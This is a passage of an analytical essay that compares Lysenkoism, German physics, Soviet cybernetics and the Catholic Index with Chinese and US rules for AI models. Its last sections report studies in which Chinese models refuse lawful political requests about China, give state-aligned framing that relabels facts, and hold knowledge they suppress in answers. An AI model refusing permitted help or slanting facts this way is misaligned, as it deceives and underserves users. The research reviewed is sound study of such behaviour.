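| Members of the agricultural academy shot, 1936–38 | 12 of 52 | The purge had many other causes |
| Staff of Vavilov's plant institute | At least 10 leading researchers shot or dead in prison, 12 imprisoned or exiled, more than 26 dismissed | The list is far from complete |
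| Teachers dismissed in autumn 1948 | 127, including 66 professors | Covers one autumn |
| People dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership after the 1948 session | "Several thousands" | Does not separate demotions from dismissals |

The widely repeated figure of more than 3,000 biologists "dismissed or imprisoned" is compatible with the last row, but it combines people who lost their posts with people who went to prison. Most of the deaths came before 1948 and most of the dismissals after. The number of geneticists and agronomists killed in the purge is unknown.

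The length of the ban depends on which event is taken as its end. Leningrad State University resumed lectures on genetics in 1955, seven years into the ban. The first new genetics textbook came out in 1963, fifteen years into it. In most places genetics returned to the curriculum only after October 1964, when the Party removed Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor and Lysenko's last protector. Lysenko lost his remaining control over biology in 1965.

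But Lysenko's followers kept their jobs and went on teaching. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, led the agricultural academy until 1978. An unwritten ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s. In 2014 one of his former students published a book praising him as a great scientist, with support from a Russian Ministry of Culture programme. Borinskaya and colleagues note that the people who write such books learned biology from Lysenkoist textbooks.

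### Where genetics survived

The suppression was less complete than the decrees suggest. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a student of Vavilov, bred a productive, rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods but told the 1948 session that he had used Michurin's methods. He later developed high-yielding short wheats while Lysenko was still in power. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist who presided over the USSR Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed Lysenko but called the affair sad and shameful in his diary. By cooperating, he kept control of dismissals within the Academy, which lost fewer people than the universities did.

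Physicists and chemists later gave geneticists a safer place to work. Several of the Academy's physics institutes opened genetics laboratories in 1956 and 1957. Rapoport returned to research at the Institute of Chemical Physics, and Sos Alikhanian, another of the eight who had defended genetics in 1948, moved to Igor Kurchatov's atomic energy institute. Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky had studied the biological effects of radiation in a closed laboratory of the atomic project since the late 1940s. The government gave physicists more freedom than it gave biologists because it needed nuclear weapons. It also needed to know how radiation affected living things.

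Geneticists outside these institutes were still open to political attack. *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008) recounts that in a June 1959 speech Khrushchev praised Lysenko and reprimanded the Academy's Siberian branch for putting Dubinin in charge of its new genetics institute.

### How much of the hunger was Lysenko's doing

The dates of the Soviet famines don't fit some popular accounts, which blame Lysenko for them. About six million people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933, after collectivization and grain seizures had wrecked farming. The government had ordered the use of vernalization only in 1931. About two million more died in the famine after the Second World War. Both famines came before the ban on genetics. They help to explain Lysenko's rise, because a hungry country had strong reasons to believe in a quick remedy.

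Lysenko's techniques wasted labour and seed, and some of them lowered yields. Nobody has a reliable national figure for the lost grain. Any estimate would have to separate his influence from the effects of drought, war damage and collective farming, and would depend on harvest reports that officials had reason to inflate.

The loss from banning genetics is even harder to calculate. Soviet farms could not have used most of the country's advanced genetics right away. In *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), which Mikulak reviewed, the historian David Joravsky found that Soviet farmers were using methods that Western Europe had used between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. Better ploughing and fertiliser would probably have helped them more in the short run. The ban did more harm later. When Lysenko told the 1948 session that Americans had found no practical use for genetics, American farmers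 were already planting most of their maize with hybrids that breeders had developed from genetic research. Soviet biologists also missed the start of molecular biology after the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, and lacked the training to catch up quickly.

### Ideology or patronage

Historians disagree about why the Soviet leadership chose Lysenko. Soyfer, a biologist who wrote his book as a dissident in the 1980s, considers the affair a logical result of the Party's claim to direct science and its belief that workers and peasants should control the intelligentsia. Joravsky rejects the idea that Lysenko's theory followed from Marxism. He stresses the backwardness of Soviet farming and Stalin's habit of judging a theory by its practical results. Lysenko's followers exploited that habit by reporting successes that had not happened. Loren Graham, another historian of Soviet science, also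 found little connection between Lysenko's biology and the official philosophy. Offord's *Stamping Out Science, 1948* cites Graham on how attractive officials found a quick fix.

Krementsov puts more weight on competition for patrons. His account with deJong-Lambert shows that geneticists and Lysenkoists both courted officials and claimed to be the true heirs of Marx and Darwin. Roll-Hansen thinks the leaders sincerely believed Lysenko was right. He argues that the country had built its research institutes too fast for them to maintain normal standards, and that Marxist theory encouraged wishful thinking by blurring the line between facts and values. He also notes that Stalin systematically cut the phrase "bourgeois science" from Lysenko's 1948 speech, which suggests that Stalin wanted to present the theory as true for everyone, not just for communists.

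The events of early 1948 are hard to explain by ideology alone. Kojevnikov notes that the Party's ideological officials, who presumably knew what Marxism required, were leaning towards genetics that spring. Lysenko won because he could appeal to Stalin, who already believed in the inheritance of acquired traits. Patronage explains fairly well why Lysenko won, but not why his opponents had to stop teaching. Explaining that requires Soyfer's point about the Party's power over science, since in most countries a scientist who gains a president's favour gets a larger budget, but his rivals can keep teaching.

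*The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (2012) accepts that the Lysenko affair damaged biology and farming but argues that it was not typical of how ideology affected Soviet science, which did not decline overall.

### China's adoption of the doctrine, and Qingdao

China imported Michurinist biology from 1948, at first mainly through translations and visiting Soviet speakers. In 1952 the Communist Party gave it a monopoly and banned genetics from teaching, research and publication, hoping to improve harvests for the first Five-Year Plan. Some geneticists had already left China. One was C. C. Li, a sharp critic of Lysenko who later became the first Chinese American president of the American Society of Human Genetics, according to *In memory of Prof. C. C. Li*.

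The monopoly lasted only four years. Chinese leaders had begun to worry about depending on Soviet experts while wasting their own, and biologists in the Soviet Union and East Germany were now attacking Lysenko's ideas. In August 1956, at Mao Zedong's prompting, scientists from both sides met in Qingdao. *The influence of Lysenkoism on China's genetics* (Long, 1993) describes the meeting as the start of a period of free debate between the two schools. The Party lifted the ban and decided that scientists should settle scientific disputes themselves. Genetics had largely recovered by the mid-1960s, although many geneticists suffered in later campaigns against intellectuals.

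Bad agricultural science still reached farms after Qingdao. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt from 1958 to industrialise rapidly, officials promoted planting seeds very close together. Fourie's *What was the Great Leap Forward?* traces this to Soviet advisers who taught that plants of the same kind would not compete with each other. Lysenko had long denied such competition.

As in the Soviet Union, this theory was not the main cause of China's famine of 1959 to 1961. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) attributes the collapse in grain output to central planners, who moved farm resources into industry and took so much grain that peasants were too hungry to work well. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) provides evidence that local officials also contributed by competing to report the enormous harvests they knew Mao wanted to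 hear of. Although geneticists were free to argue with Michurinists by then, county officials still had good reason not to report a failed crop.

### What did the damage

Scientists often believe wrong theories, and Lysenko's might have done limited harm if it had remained one of several. Until August 1948 it had roughly that position in Soviet universities, and students could still learn genetics and compare the two. After that, only Lysenko's theory was permitted, and no teacher could safely suggest another to a student who noticed that vernalized wheat produced ordinary offspring.

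The state also punished the people best able to test the theory, and Lysenko's followers deliberately avoided rigorous trials. In East Germany, however, the plant geneticist Hans Stubbe said that Lysenko was surely right but that the world needed more proof, and then repeated Lysenko's experiments under carefully controlled conditions. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* recounts that the results were consistently the opposite of Lysenko's, which seriously weakened the doctrine there. Stubbe needed only an institute and enough protection to publish what he found, not a new theory or equipment.

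Soviet leaders had trouble learning of failures. A farm manager who reported that vernalization had failed risked being treated as one of the enemies Lysenko complained about. Even good results misled the leadership. When Luk'ianenko credited his wheat to Michurin, leaders in Moscow took a success of genetics as evidence for Lysenko.

Some reports of Lysenko's failures did reach the Soviet leadership. Biologists sent the Central Committee many complaints after the war, and by the early 1950s Stalin himself had heard of the failures and allowed a journal to criticise Lysenko. But Stalin died in 1953, and Lysenko won over Khrushchev with new promises of bigger harvests. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's domination of biology. They included the physicist Lev Landau and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, whom the government could hardly risk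 punishing. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy the next year, but he stayed on as Khrushchev's personal adviser on farming and regained the presidency for a time in 1961.

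## Other enforced doctrines and how far AI rules resemble them

Lysenko did unusual damage even by Soviet standards. In the last years of Stalin's life, Soviet scholars held public "discussions" in which they accused each other of ideological mistakes and asked politicians to judge. Five large discussions, on biology, linguistics, philosophy, physiology and political economy, attracted Stalin's attention, and hundreds of smaller ones took place. The historian Kojevnikov (1996) finds no clear principle that determined who won. Some of these disputes did extreme damage, some did a little good, and many made no difference.

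In linguistics, Stalin sided with mainstream science. The followers of Nikolai Marr had promoted an anti-Western "new doctrine on language" that could have become another Lysenkoism. In June 1950 Stalin joined a debate about it in *Pravda*, and Soviet linguists returned to the comparative methods used abroad. Lysenkoism is therefore one of the worst cases by which to judge AI rules, and milder cases help show which features of an enforced doctrine cause harm.

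### German physics

Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, led a movement for *Deutsche Physik*, or "German physics". They attacked Einstein's theory of relativity as "Jewish physics" and wanted to fill German universities with "Aryan" physicists. Stark argued in 1938 that Nordic scientists rely on experiments, while Jewish scientists rely on dogmatic theory. Lenard had joined the Nazi Party early, and both men expected the government to impose their views.

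It never fully did. When an SS newspaper called Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, a "White Jew", his mother telephoned the mother of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and asked for help. Himmler ordered an investigation, which cleared Heisenberg, and then forbade further attacks on him. Heisenberg went on to use the supposedly Jewish theories in Germany's nuclear project. Stark spent much of the Nazi period fighting with bureaucrats.

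The movement did affect teaching. Rudolf Tomaschek, its leading theorist, re-edited a famous physics textbook. He kept the Lorentz transformation, the equations relating times and distances measured by observers moving at different speeds, but left out Einstein's name and his interpretation of them. A student could learn to calculate correctly from this book without learning what the equations imply about time. A chatbot with state-aligned framing can similarly give correct facts while leaving out what they imply.

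The government did much more harm by dismissing scientists. It began to remove Jewish and politically unwelcome professors in 1933, and after the Nuremberg race laws of 1935 no Jewish physics professors remained. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these dismissals to estimate how heavily research depends on people. Some departments lost many scientists and others lost few, for reasons that had little to do with the promise of their research, so comparing them comes close to an experiment. Waldinger made the same kind of comparison using Second World War bombing, which destroyed some departments' buildings and spared others.

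A department that lost 10 percent of its scientists to dismissals produced 0.2 standard deviations less research in the short run. If output followed a bell curve, this would move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment to bombing reduced a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations, which would move an average department to about the 48th percentile. The damage from the dismissals persisted after the damage from bombing had disappeared.

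In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger used the same dismissals to study who else was harmed. Professors who kept their posts did not become less productive when good colleagues in their department left, but their doctoral students did worse. Professors relied more on co-authors, who could work anywhere, while most students had not yet built a network outside their university.

These results measure the effect of losing scientists, not of teaching "German physics". The Nazis dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics, so German science would have lost almost as much even if nobody in the government had questioned relativity.

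### Soviet physics and the bomb

Soviet physicists faced a more serious threat. Relativity and quantum mechanics were hard to reconcile with *dialectical materialism*, the official Soviet philosophy, which holds that matter exists independently of anyone's mind and that people can come to know it. Quantum mechanics seemed to limit what people could know about nature, so its critics called it "idealist". Kojevnikov shows that physicists and philosophers were on both sides of the dispute, and that both sides claimed to be dialectical materialists, although many physicists later remembered it as a war between ignorant philosophers and real scientists.

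After Lysenko's victory in August 1948, physicists at Moscow University saw a chance to attack their rivals in the Academy of Sciences, who controlled the best journals and most of the resources. Sergei Kaftanov, the minister of higher education, and Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president, asked the Party for permission to hold a national conference. The organisers met 41 times in three months. The university's supporters attended at least twice as often as their opponents and spoke at least three times as much. They searched colleagues' books for idealism, and some of them joined the campaign against "cosmopolitans", which mostly targeted Jews. Even Vavilov's draft speech criticised the terms "spontaneous" and "annihilation" as philosophically incorrect.

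The organisers invited 600 people to the conference, planned for 21 March 1949, but it never took place. According to a famous story, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, warned that it would interfere with his work. *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), an American Spectator review of the historian David Holloway's book, repeats a version in which Stalin cancelled the meeting and told Lavrentiy Beria, the police chief overseeing the project, "Leave them in peace". *The nuclear shield in the ’thirty-year war’ of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) also connects the physicists' defence to nuclear weapons.

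Kojevnikov found no document that supports the story. Kurchatov had not yet built a bomb, so his position was not secure, and no Soviet official could admit that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. In the archives, the decision looks like a bureaucratic trick. Kaftanov proposed moving the conference to May. The Party's propaganda chief, Dmitry Shepilov, recommended postponing it without setting a date. The Party's Secretariat approved Shepilov's recommendation on 9 April, apparently without much discussion, and by October an official had filed the conference as "canceled".

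This is good evidence of who made the decision but weaker evidence of why. A private warning to Beria might not have left a document, and Stalin had told Kurchatov in 1946 to spare no expense. The organisers had also avoided criticising anyone who worked on the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway describes how a Party group investigated Lev Altshuler, a bomb physicist who had openly defended genetics. The head of the weapons laboratory told Beria he needed Altshuler, and Beria left him alone. Holloway thinks Beria protected scientists only while they were useful.

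The bomb protected particular people more clearly than it protected theories. According to Kojevnikov, the conference would not have banned relativity or quantum mechanics even if it had gone ahead. Its draft resolution criticised individuals and asked for new journal editors and more money for universities. Supporters of modern physics already held most of the important posts, and no rival had promised Stalin quick results from a different theory, as Lysenko had.

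Physicists also benefited from a division of labour that Lenin had described, in which experts dealt with the special problems of physics while philosophers and politicians judged what the results meant. Vavilov defended this boundary constantly. He was willing to write that modern physics confirmed Lenin's philosophy, so long as nobody used the philosophy to correct the physics. The division did not protect every subject. Critics could attack relativistic cosmology for allowing the universe to be finite, and cosmologists had no weapon to offer the state in return.

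Soviet leaders could also check physics more easily than farming. A weapons designer could not hide a failed bomb, whereas Lysenko could blame a failed harvest on the weather or his enemies. After the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949, Beria, who distrusted his scientists, drove to a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked whether this explosion had looked the same.

### Cybernetics, from pseudoscience to official favourite

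*Cybernetics* is the study of how machines and living things control themselves through feedback, as a thermostat does when it switches off the heating in a warm room. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the subject in the 1940s. In May 1950 Boris Agapov, a Soviet science journalist, mocked Wiener and American "thinking machines" in a newspaper article. He took his information from an issue of *Time* magazine, and no Soviet authority had asked him to write the article.

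Other people nevertheless took the article as a sign of official policy. Libraries withdrew Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, and more journalists attacked the subject because they needed American ideas to denounce. Most had never read Wiener, so they repeated earlier attacks and went a little further each time. A 1954 dictionary of philosophy called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience". The whole campaign produced only about ten publications. Stalin wanted better computers and, as Yuri Zhdanov remembered it, never opposed cybernetics.

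*Cybernetics* was still available in at least one secret library, at the Special Construction Bureau, where Anatoly Kitov, an army computer scientist, found it and decided that the newspapers were wrong. In 1955, after Stalin's death, he and two colleagues defended cybernetics in a leading philosophy journal that had attacked the subject two years earlier. In 1956 Soviet delegates to an international congress reported that their country was behind in computer technology. A Russian translation of the book came out in 1958, and in 1961 the Party declared cybernetics a major tool for building communism.

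The reversal helped other sciences. A new Council on Cybernetics sheltered geneticists under the name "biological cybernetics" while Lysenko was still powerful. But official approval caused distortions too, because ambitious scientists began to call all sorts of work cybernetics.

It is hard to say how much harm the campaign did. Aksel Berg, a deputy defence minister, blamed it in secret reports for the poor state of Soviet information science, but he was lobbying for the subject at the time. The country lost several years of open discussion. It recovered much faster than from Lysenkoism, because the state had not removed a generation of specialists or trained their students in a rival theory, and because military engineers needed the subject.

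### The Catholic Index

In 1559 Pope Paul IV published the first long Roman list of forbidden books, and the Catholic Church continued to issue such a list, the *Index*, until 1948. Censors listed works of astronomy and philosophy as well as religious books. In 1533 Pope Clement VII had heard of Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun and liked it, but in 1616 the Church condemned it as absurd and heretical.

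*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023, *Economic Journal*) estimates how much this censorship harmed scholarship. The study covers about 2,900 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. Blasutto and de la Croix counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions, and checked whether the scholar was on the Index.

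The median Italian scholar of 1470–1539 had 93 publications, and the median scholar of 1680–1749 had 27. In Britain the median rose from 77 to 137. At first, the Church was most likely to censor the most productive Italians. Among scholars of 1470–1539, those on its Index of banned books had a median of roughly 1,180 publications. By 1680–1749 their median had fallen to about 174, and the share of scholars on the Index had fallen from 11 to 5 percent. The best scholars may have moved to safer subjects, but the Church may also have changed whom it censored.

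To separate these effects, Blasutto and de la Croix built a mathematical model with two kinds of book, "compliant" and "revolutionary". Each generation reads some of the previous generation's books, keeps the best idea of each kind and adds ideas of its own. Printers then choose between a compliant and a revolutionary manuscript based on quality and price. The censor removes a fraction *β* of the revolutionary books before the next generation can read them.

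Let *m* be the share of authors who are revolutionary, so that the odds are *m*/(1 − *m*). The model's equations then reduce to a simple rule:

next generation's odds = (1 − *β*) × (this generation's odds)²

The odds enter twice because revolutionary ideas benefit both from being better and from filling more of the bookshops. Without censorship, the revolutionary share grows whenever it is above 50 percent. Censorship in Italy removed an estimated 18 percent of revolutionary books, which raises the tipping point to 1/(2 − 0.18), or about 55 percent. Italy's estimated share in 1470–1539 was about 52 percent, so in this model it grows without censorship and declines with it. Starting from 51.5 percent, the share rises to 53, 56 and 62 percent over the next three 70-year periods without censorship, and falls to 48, 41 and 29 percent with it.

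They conclude that without censorship, the average *logarithm* of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher in 1680–1749. Because the percentage applies to the logarithm, it implies a far larger difference in publications: about 130 for a typical Italian scholar instead of 30, compared with about 106 in Britain. Half of the loss comes from books that later scholars could not read, and half from talent that moved into compliant subjects.

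An effect this large from one cause calls for caution. Blasutto and de la Croix varied their assumptions and samples and got estimates from 27 to 59 percent. They also tested a rival explanation, Italy's economic decline, and found that steady incomes would have raised the figure by only 12 percent. But their model has a tipping point built in, so one kind of book must eventually take over unless the share sits exactly at that point. A count of library holdings also partly measures fame, since printers kept reissuing celebrated authors long after their deaths. The study gives good reason to think the Index did substantial harm, but much less reason to trust the exact figure.

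Many censored authors suffered little. The Church burned Giordano Bruno and imprisoned Galileo, but the poet John Barclay moved to Rome at the Pope's invitation eight years after his name appeared on the Index. Bernardino Ciaffoni had been dead for 17 years when the Church banned his work. In the main version of the model, nobody punishes authors, and all the damage comes from the next generation being unable to read censored work.

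### The AI rules beside the historical cases

| Case | What the authority controlled | Facts or values | Penalties | Other sources | How errors came or come to light | How one decision spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German physics | Posts and some teaching | Theories of physics, judged by race | Dismissal, mainly for ancestry or politics | Foreign journals and most German physicists | Experiments and military research | Through a department to its students |
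| Soviet genetics | Research, teaching and publications | Facts | Loss of post; before 1948, also prison or death | Very few inside the country | Failed harvests, which officials often hid | By decree to every institute and school |
| Soviet cybernetics | Newspapers and libraries | Mostly values | Public denunciation | At least one secret library | Comparison with American computers | Journalists copied each other |
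| Catholic Index | Books | Both | Bans; for some people, loss of property, prison or death | Books printed abroad | Scientific progress abroad | Through missing books to later generations |
| China's AI rules | Training data and chatbot answers | Mostly values, but also political and historical facts | Warnings, suspension, prosecution for crimes | A censored press and internet; many foreign sites blocked | Outside tests and comparison with foreign sources | One model reaches millions of users |
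| US procurement rules | Models that agencies buy | Accuracy and political neutrality | Loss of a contract and some costs | All private sources, including other chatbots | Staff complaints, tests, the press and courts | Through agencies, and to private users if the vendor sells one version |

### Where the comparison is unfair

Neither country's AI rules remove scientists from their posts. Such removals did the most lasting damage in Germany and much of the damage in Soviet biology. A Chinese geneticist who dislikes a chatbot's answers can still run experiments, teach and publish. China's rules also exempt models that companies and universities build but don't offer to the public.

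Most of science is outside the rules' political aims. China's list of 31 risks does not prescribe a theory of heredity, and the national standard says that answers should agree with common scientific knowledge. China's leaders also have a strong interest in accurate technical models, much as Stalin did in accurate physics. A model that makes mistakes in chemistry or programming will lose customers, and engineers will notice when its designs fail.

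A rule about values may never conflict with an experiment, and a chatbot's praise of national unity doesn't make crops fail. Vavilov's arrangement with the Party gives some reason to think that a science can survive a good deal of official philosophy if experts still decide the technical questions.

The American rules resemble these cases even less, because an official who distrusts an agency's chatbot can ask a private one the same question at home. They are closer to the campaign against cybernetics than to Lysenkoism. Under both the rules and that campaign, people had to guess what the authorities disliked, which encourages them to remove too much. But a cautious contractor takes nothing out of American libraries, whereas Soviet readers lost access to Wiener's book.

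### Where it holds

If Blasutto and de la Croix are even roughly right, a censor can do lasting damage by making some ideas harder to find, without imprisoning or otherwise hurting the people who had them. China's rules also make ideas harder to find, by restricting AI models' training data and answers. AI developers, whom Liu and colleagues call intermediaries in political control, resemble the printers in Blasutto and de la Croix's model of Italy. Both decide what the public can read and have commercial reasons to choose what is safe.

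Separating facts from values also protects politics and history less than it protects physics. Lysenkoism and China's Great Leap Forward both did more harm because failures went unreported. An accurate report of a failed policy is factual, but it can easily harm the nation's image. China's rules therefore put the most pressure on the information a government most needs when it has made a mistake. Politics and history also have nothing like a bomb test, which would have shown Beria at once if his scientists were wrong.

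AI rules are harder to see than older kinds of censorship. The Church published the Index, so an Italian scholar could learn which books it had banned and try to get them from abroad. The Soviet Academy of Sciences announced by decree that it was closing genetics laboratories. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, give their lists of blocked keywords to the regulator, not to their users. When an answer is slanted toward the state's position, the user has no banned title to look for elsewhere.

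People often enforce a doctrine unevenly, and others, like the wheat breeder Luk'ianenko, work around it. A sympathetic lecturer might tell students things that the textbook left out. A company that trains one model removes most of this variety, because all its users get answers from the same weights and filters. China's hundreds of millions of AI users also far outnumber the readers of any Soviet textbook.

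Central control of a model also makes some mistakes easier to correct. A company can remove a filter or rewrite a system prompt in a day, far faster than Soviet geneticists could replace their lost mutant strains. Facts that the company filtered out of the training data are harder to restore, and users who already read the earlier answers won't automatically get a correction.

How much harm this does depends on what else people read. In Waldinger's studies, established professors had contacts outside their university and coped with the loss of good colleagues, while doctoral students did not cope as well. Similarly, a historian who already knows the archives can spot what a chatbot has left out, but a schoolchild who uses the chatbot as an encyclopedia probably can't. Chinese users who have doubts also have fewer uncensored sources to check.

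Lysenkoism is therefore a poor guide to what China's AI rules will do to science as a whole. The Index is a better comparison, because it controlled what people could read and left most scholars in their jobs. The American procurement rules don't closely resemble any of these cases, and would resemble one more only if vendors changed the models they sell to everybody.

The Chinese rules would become more like Lysenkoism if officials used them to settle a scientific dispute, for example by deciding which explanation of an epidemic a chatbot may give. They could also become more like the Index without any change in the law. In the Italian model, censorship did most of its damage over several generations, as each generation learned from the books the previous one had been allowed to leave. The same could happen with AI if developers train new models on the answers of older ones, or if future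 scholars first learn about a subject from a chatbot instead of a library.

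## Whether the rules make models less reliable

Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics, or answer them with official claims, more often than American models do. It is much less certain whether China's rules also make models worse at unrelated tasks such as writing code.

### Questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

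The results for accuracy are less clear-cut. Pan and Xu called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it missed the key parts of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses failed this test, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the GPT models, at about 8 percent. BaiChuan's low figure may partly reflect how seldom it answered, since a model that declines a question can't get it wrong. Some wrong answers come from a shortage of training text on the subject rather than censorship.

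Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training text, different customers or weaker engineering could explain the gap. They asked the same questions in English, and the language mattered much less than a model's country of origin. They looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects people in China can discuss publicly. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap with the American models shrank. A model that was generally overcautious or badly built would have refused both kinds of question at similar rates.

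The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused least often of the four Chinese models. This may be a sign that the rules increased refusals, but ChatGLM has academic origins, so its developers may have had other reasons to restrict it less. Pan and Xu warn that their comparison does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. The models date from 2023 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current models refuse.

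### Changing only the country

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different companies' models by comparing each model with itself. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition or writing a statement about a policy. Each request had three versions, differing only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. The table gives the share of English requests that the models refused.

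| Models | Request concerns China | Request concerns a foreign democracy | Request concerns an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were about 62 percentage points more likely to refuse a request about China than one about a foreign democracy. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the rest of the request was identical.

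The Chinese models also refused requests that involved organising other people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion (59.7 percent against 32.6 percent). They refused more than half of the requests to organise people even when the aim was to *support* the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors were more concerned with collective action than with criticism. But the models also refused about 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, which is more than that research would predict.

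American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, although China's rules don't bind them. The cause may be caution about users' safety or a pattern learned from training text. Meta's independent Oversight Board similarly found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise a government if its country restricts political speech (Fortune, 2026). If the American models' gap on China measures what happens without Chinese regulation, it accounts for about 23 of the 62 points, leaving 39 that the regulation could explain. This estimate is rough because the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

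The gap was also much smaller, at around 20 points, when Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese. The Chinese models were more evasive, giving heavily qualified answers or redirecting the user in 23 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting these evasions as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained smaller than in English.

In the same study, Liu and colleagues ran a broader test of whether Chinese models were especially likely to refuse harmful political requests, compared with equally harmful requests of other kinds, but the result was inconclusive. The difference between the Chinese and American groups was 18.4 points larger for political requests, but randomly relabelling the eight models produced a result at least that large 24 percent of the time. This gap disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The firm result, from changing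 the country, shows that these models treat China differently, but not that the Interim Measures are the reason.

### From refusal to official framing

A count of refusals can make a model look more open than it is. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small models that accept images and text. The researchers showed the models sensitive pictures, such as the 1989 photograph of a man blocking a column of tanks in Beijing. In some trials they left out the picture and asked about a person or event by name. An AI judge labelled refusals and state-aligned framing separately, so a model could score high on one and low on the other.

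Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen, each with 2,412 trials:

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | State-aligned framing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 7 | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

State-aligned framing rose almost sevenfold, while refusals fell by about half, with a small rise at the end. Four generations are too few to establish a trend statistically. Their results can fall in only 24 possible orders, so even an unbroken rise or fall has a 2 in 24 (0.083) probability of arising by chance, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

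The later models are also larger, and Qwen3.5 has a different architecture. The median answer length grew from 203 to 806 characters, which leaves more room for an official phrase. China's national standard would encourage the same shift, because it limits refusals of harmless questions and has no test for framing. But the study can't separate the standard's influence from these other changes.

State-aligned framing is harder to measure than refusal. When three human experts labelled a sample of 200 answers, they agreed almost perfectly on which were refusals but much less on which were state-aligned. The AI judge found fewer than half of the state-aligned answers that at least two experts identified, so the true rates may be higher. One judge found such framing 3.2 times as often in Chinese models as in the two non-Chinese ones, while another found it only 1.6 times as often. The difference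 was not statistically significant after Yang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run.

State-aligned answers were often false as well as slanted. Most answers in the study left out at least one expected fact or got something wrong. Among the answers with such a failure, 57 percent of the state-aligned ones invented or relabelled facts, for example by calling a detention facility a vocational training centre, compared with 12.9 percent of the others. But the non-Chinese models gave incomplete or incorrect answers slightly more often than the Chinese ones did. Small models of any origin omit a great deal, so the Chinese models stand out here for how often they replace the missing facts with an official account.

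*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found much the same pattern in newer and larger models. Ozerov, who works for the model evaluation company Vals AI, asked the models hundreds of political questions about China. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions. There were clear exceptions, such as when GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, was asked whether China violates human rights. It answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and researchers.

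The same model can give quite different answers in different settings. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China when he asked in Chinese, though the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a model that an American company was using it generally made its answers less favourable to China, and so did running Chinese models inside software for coding agents. His measure covers opinions as well as facts, so a favourable answer isn't necessarily inaccurate.

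US government evaluations have produced similar results. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. Its testing centre, CAISI, later found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of a set of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. A buyer who tests a model in only one language could therefore miss problems that appear in another. English tests would miss most of Kimi's agreement with the talking points, and the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused outright less often in Chinese than in English.

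### Whether the facts are still in the model

A model may give a false answer because it never learned the truth or because later training suppresses it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies this with 90 questions on 12 subjects that Chinese models tend to censor, including the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. When asked each question several times, Qwen3 models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, which would be very unlikely if they had never learned the facts.

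The models could also draw distinctions that their answers didn't reflect. When Casademunt and colleagues asked a censored model to classify its earlier answers as true or false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. In Liu and colleagues' study, three Chinese models were correct 95 percent of the time in labelling political criticism as involving no organising, yet as a group they often refused to help write such criticism.

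Casademunt and colleagues chose questions Qwen3 answered badly, so their results do not measure how often Chinese models are wrong in general. They also favored questions a model answers correctly at least sometimes over questions it always refuses. Models may lack the facts entirely on more obscure subjects, especially where a developer removed the relevant text before pre-training.

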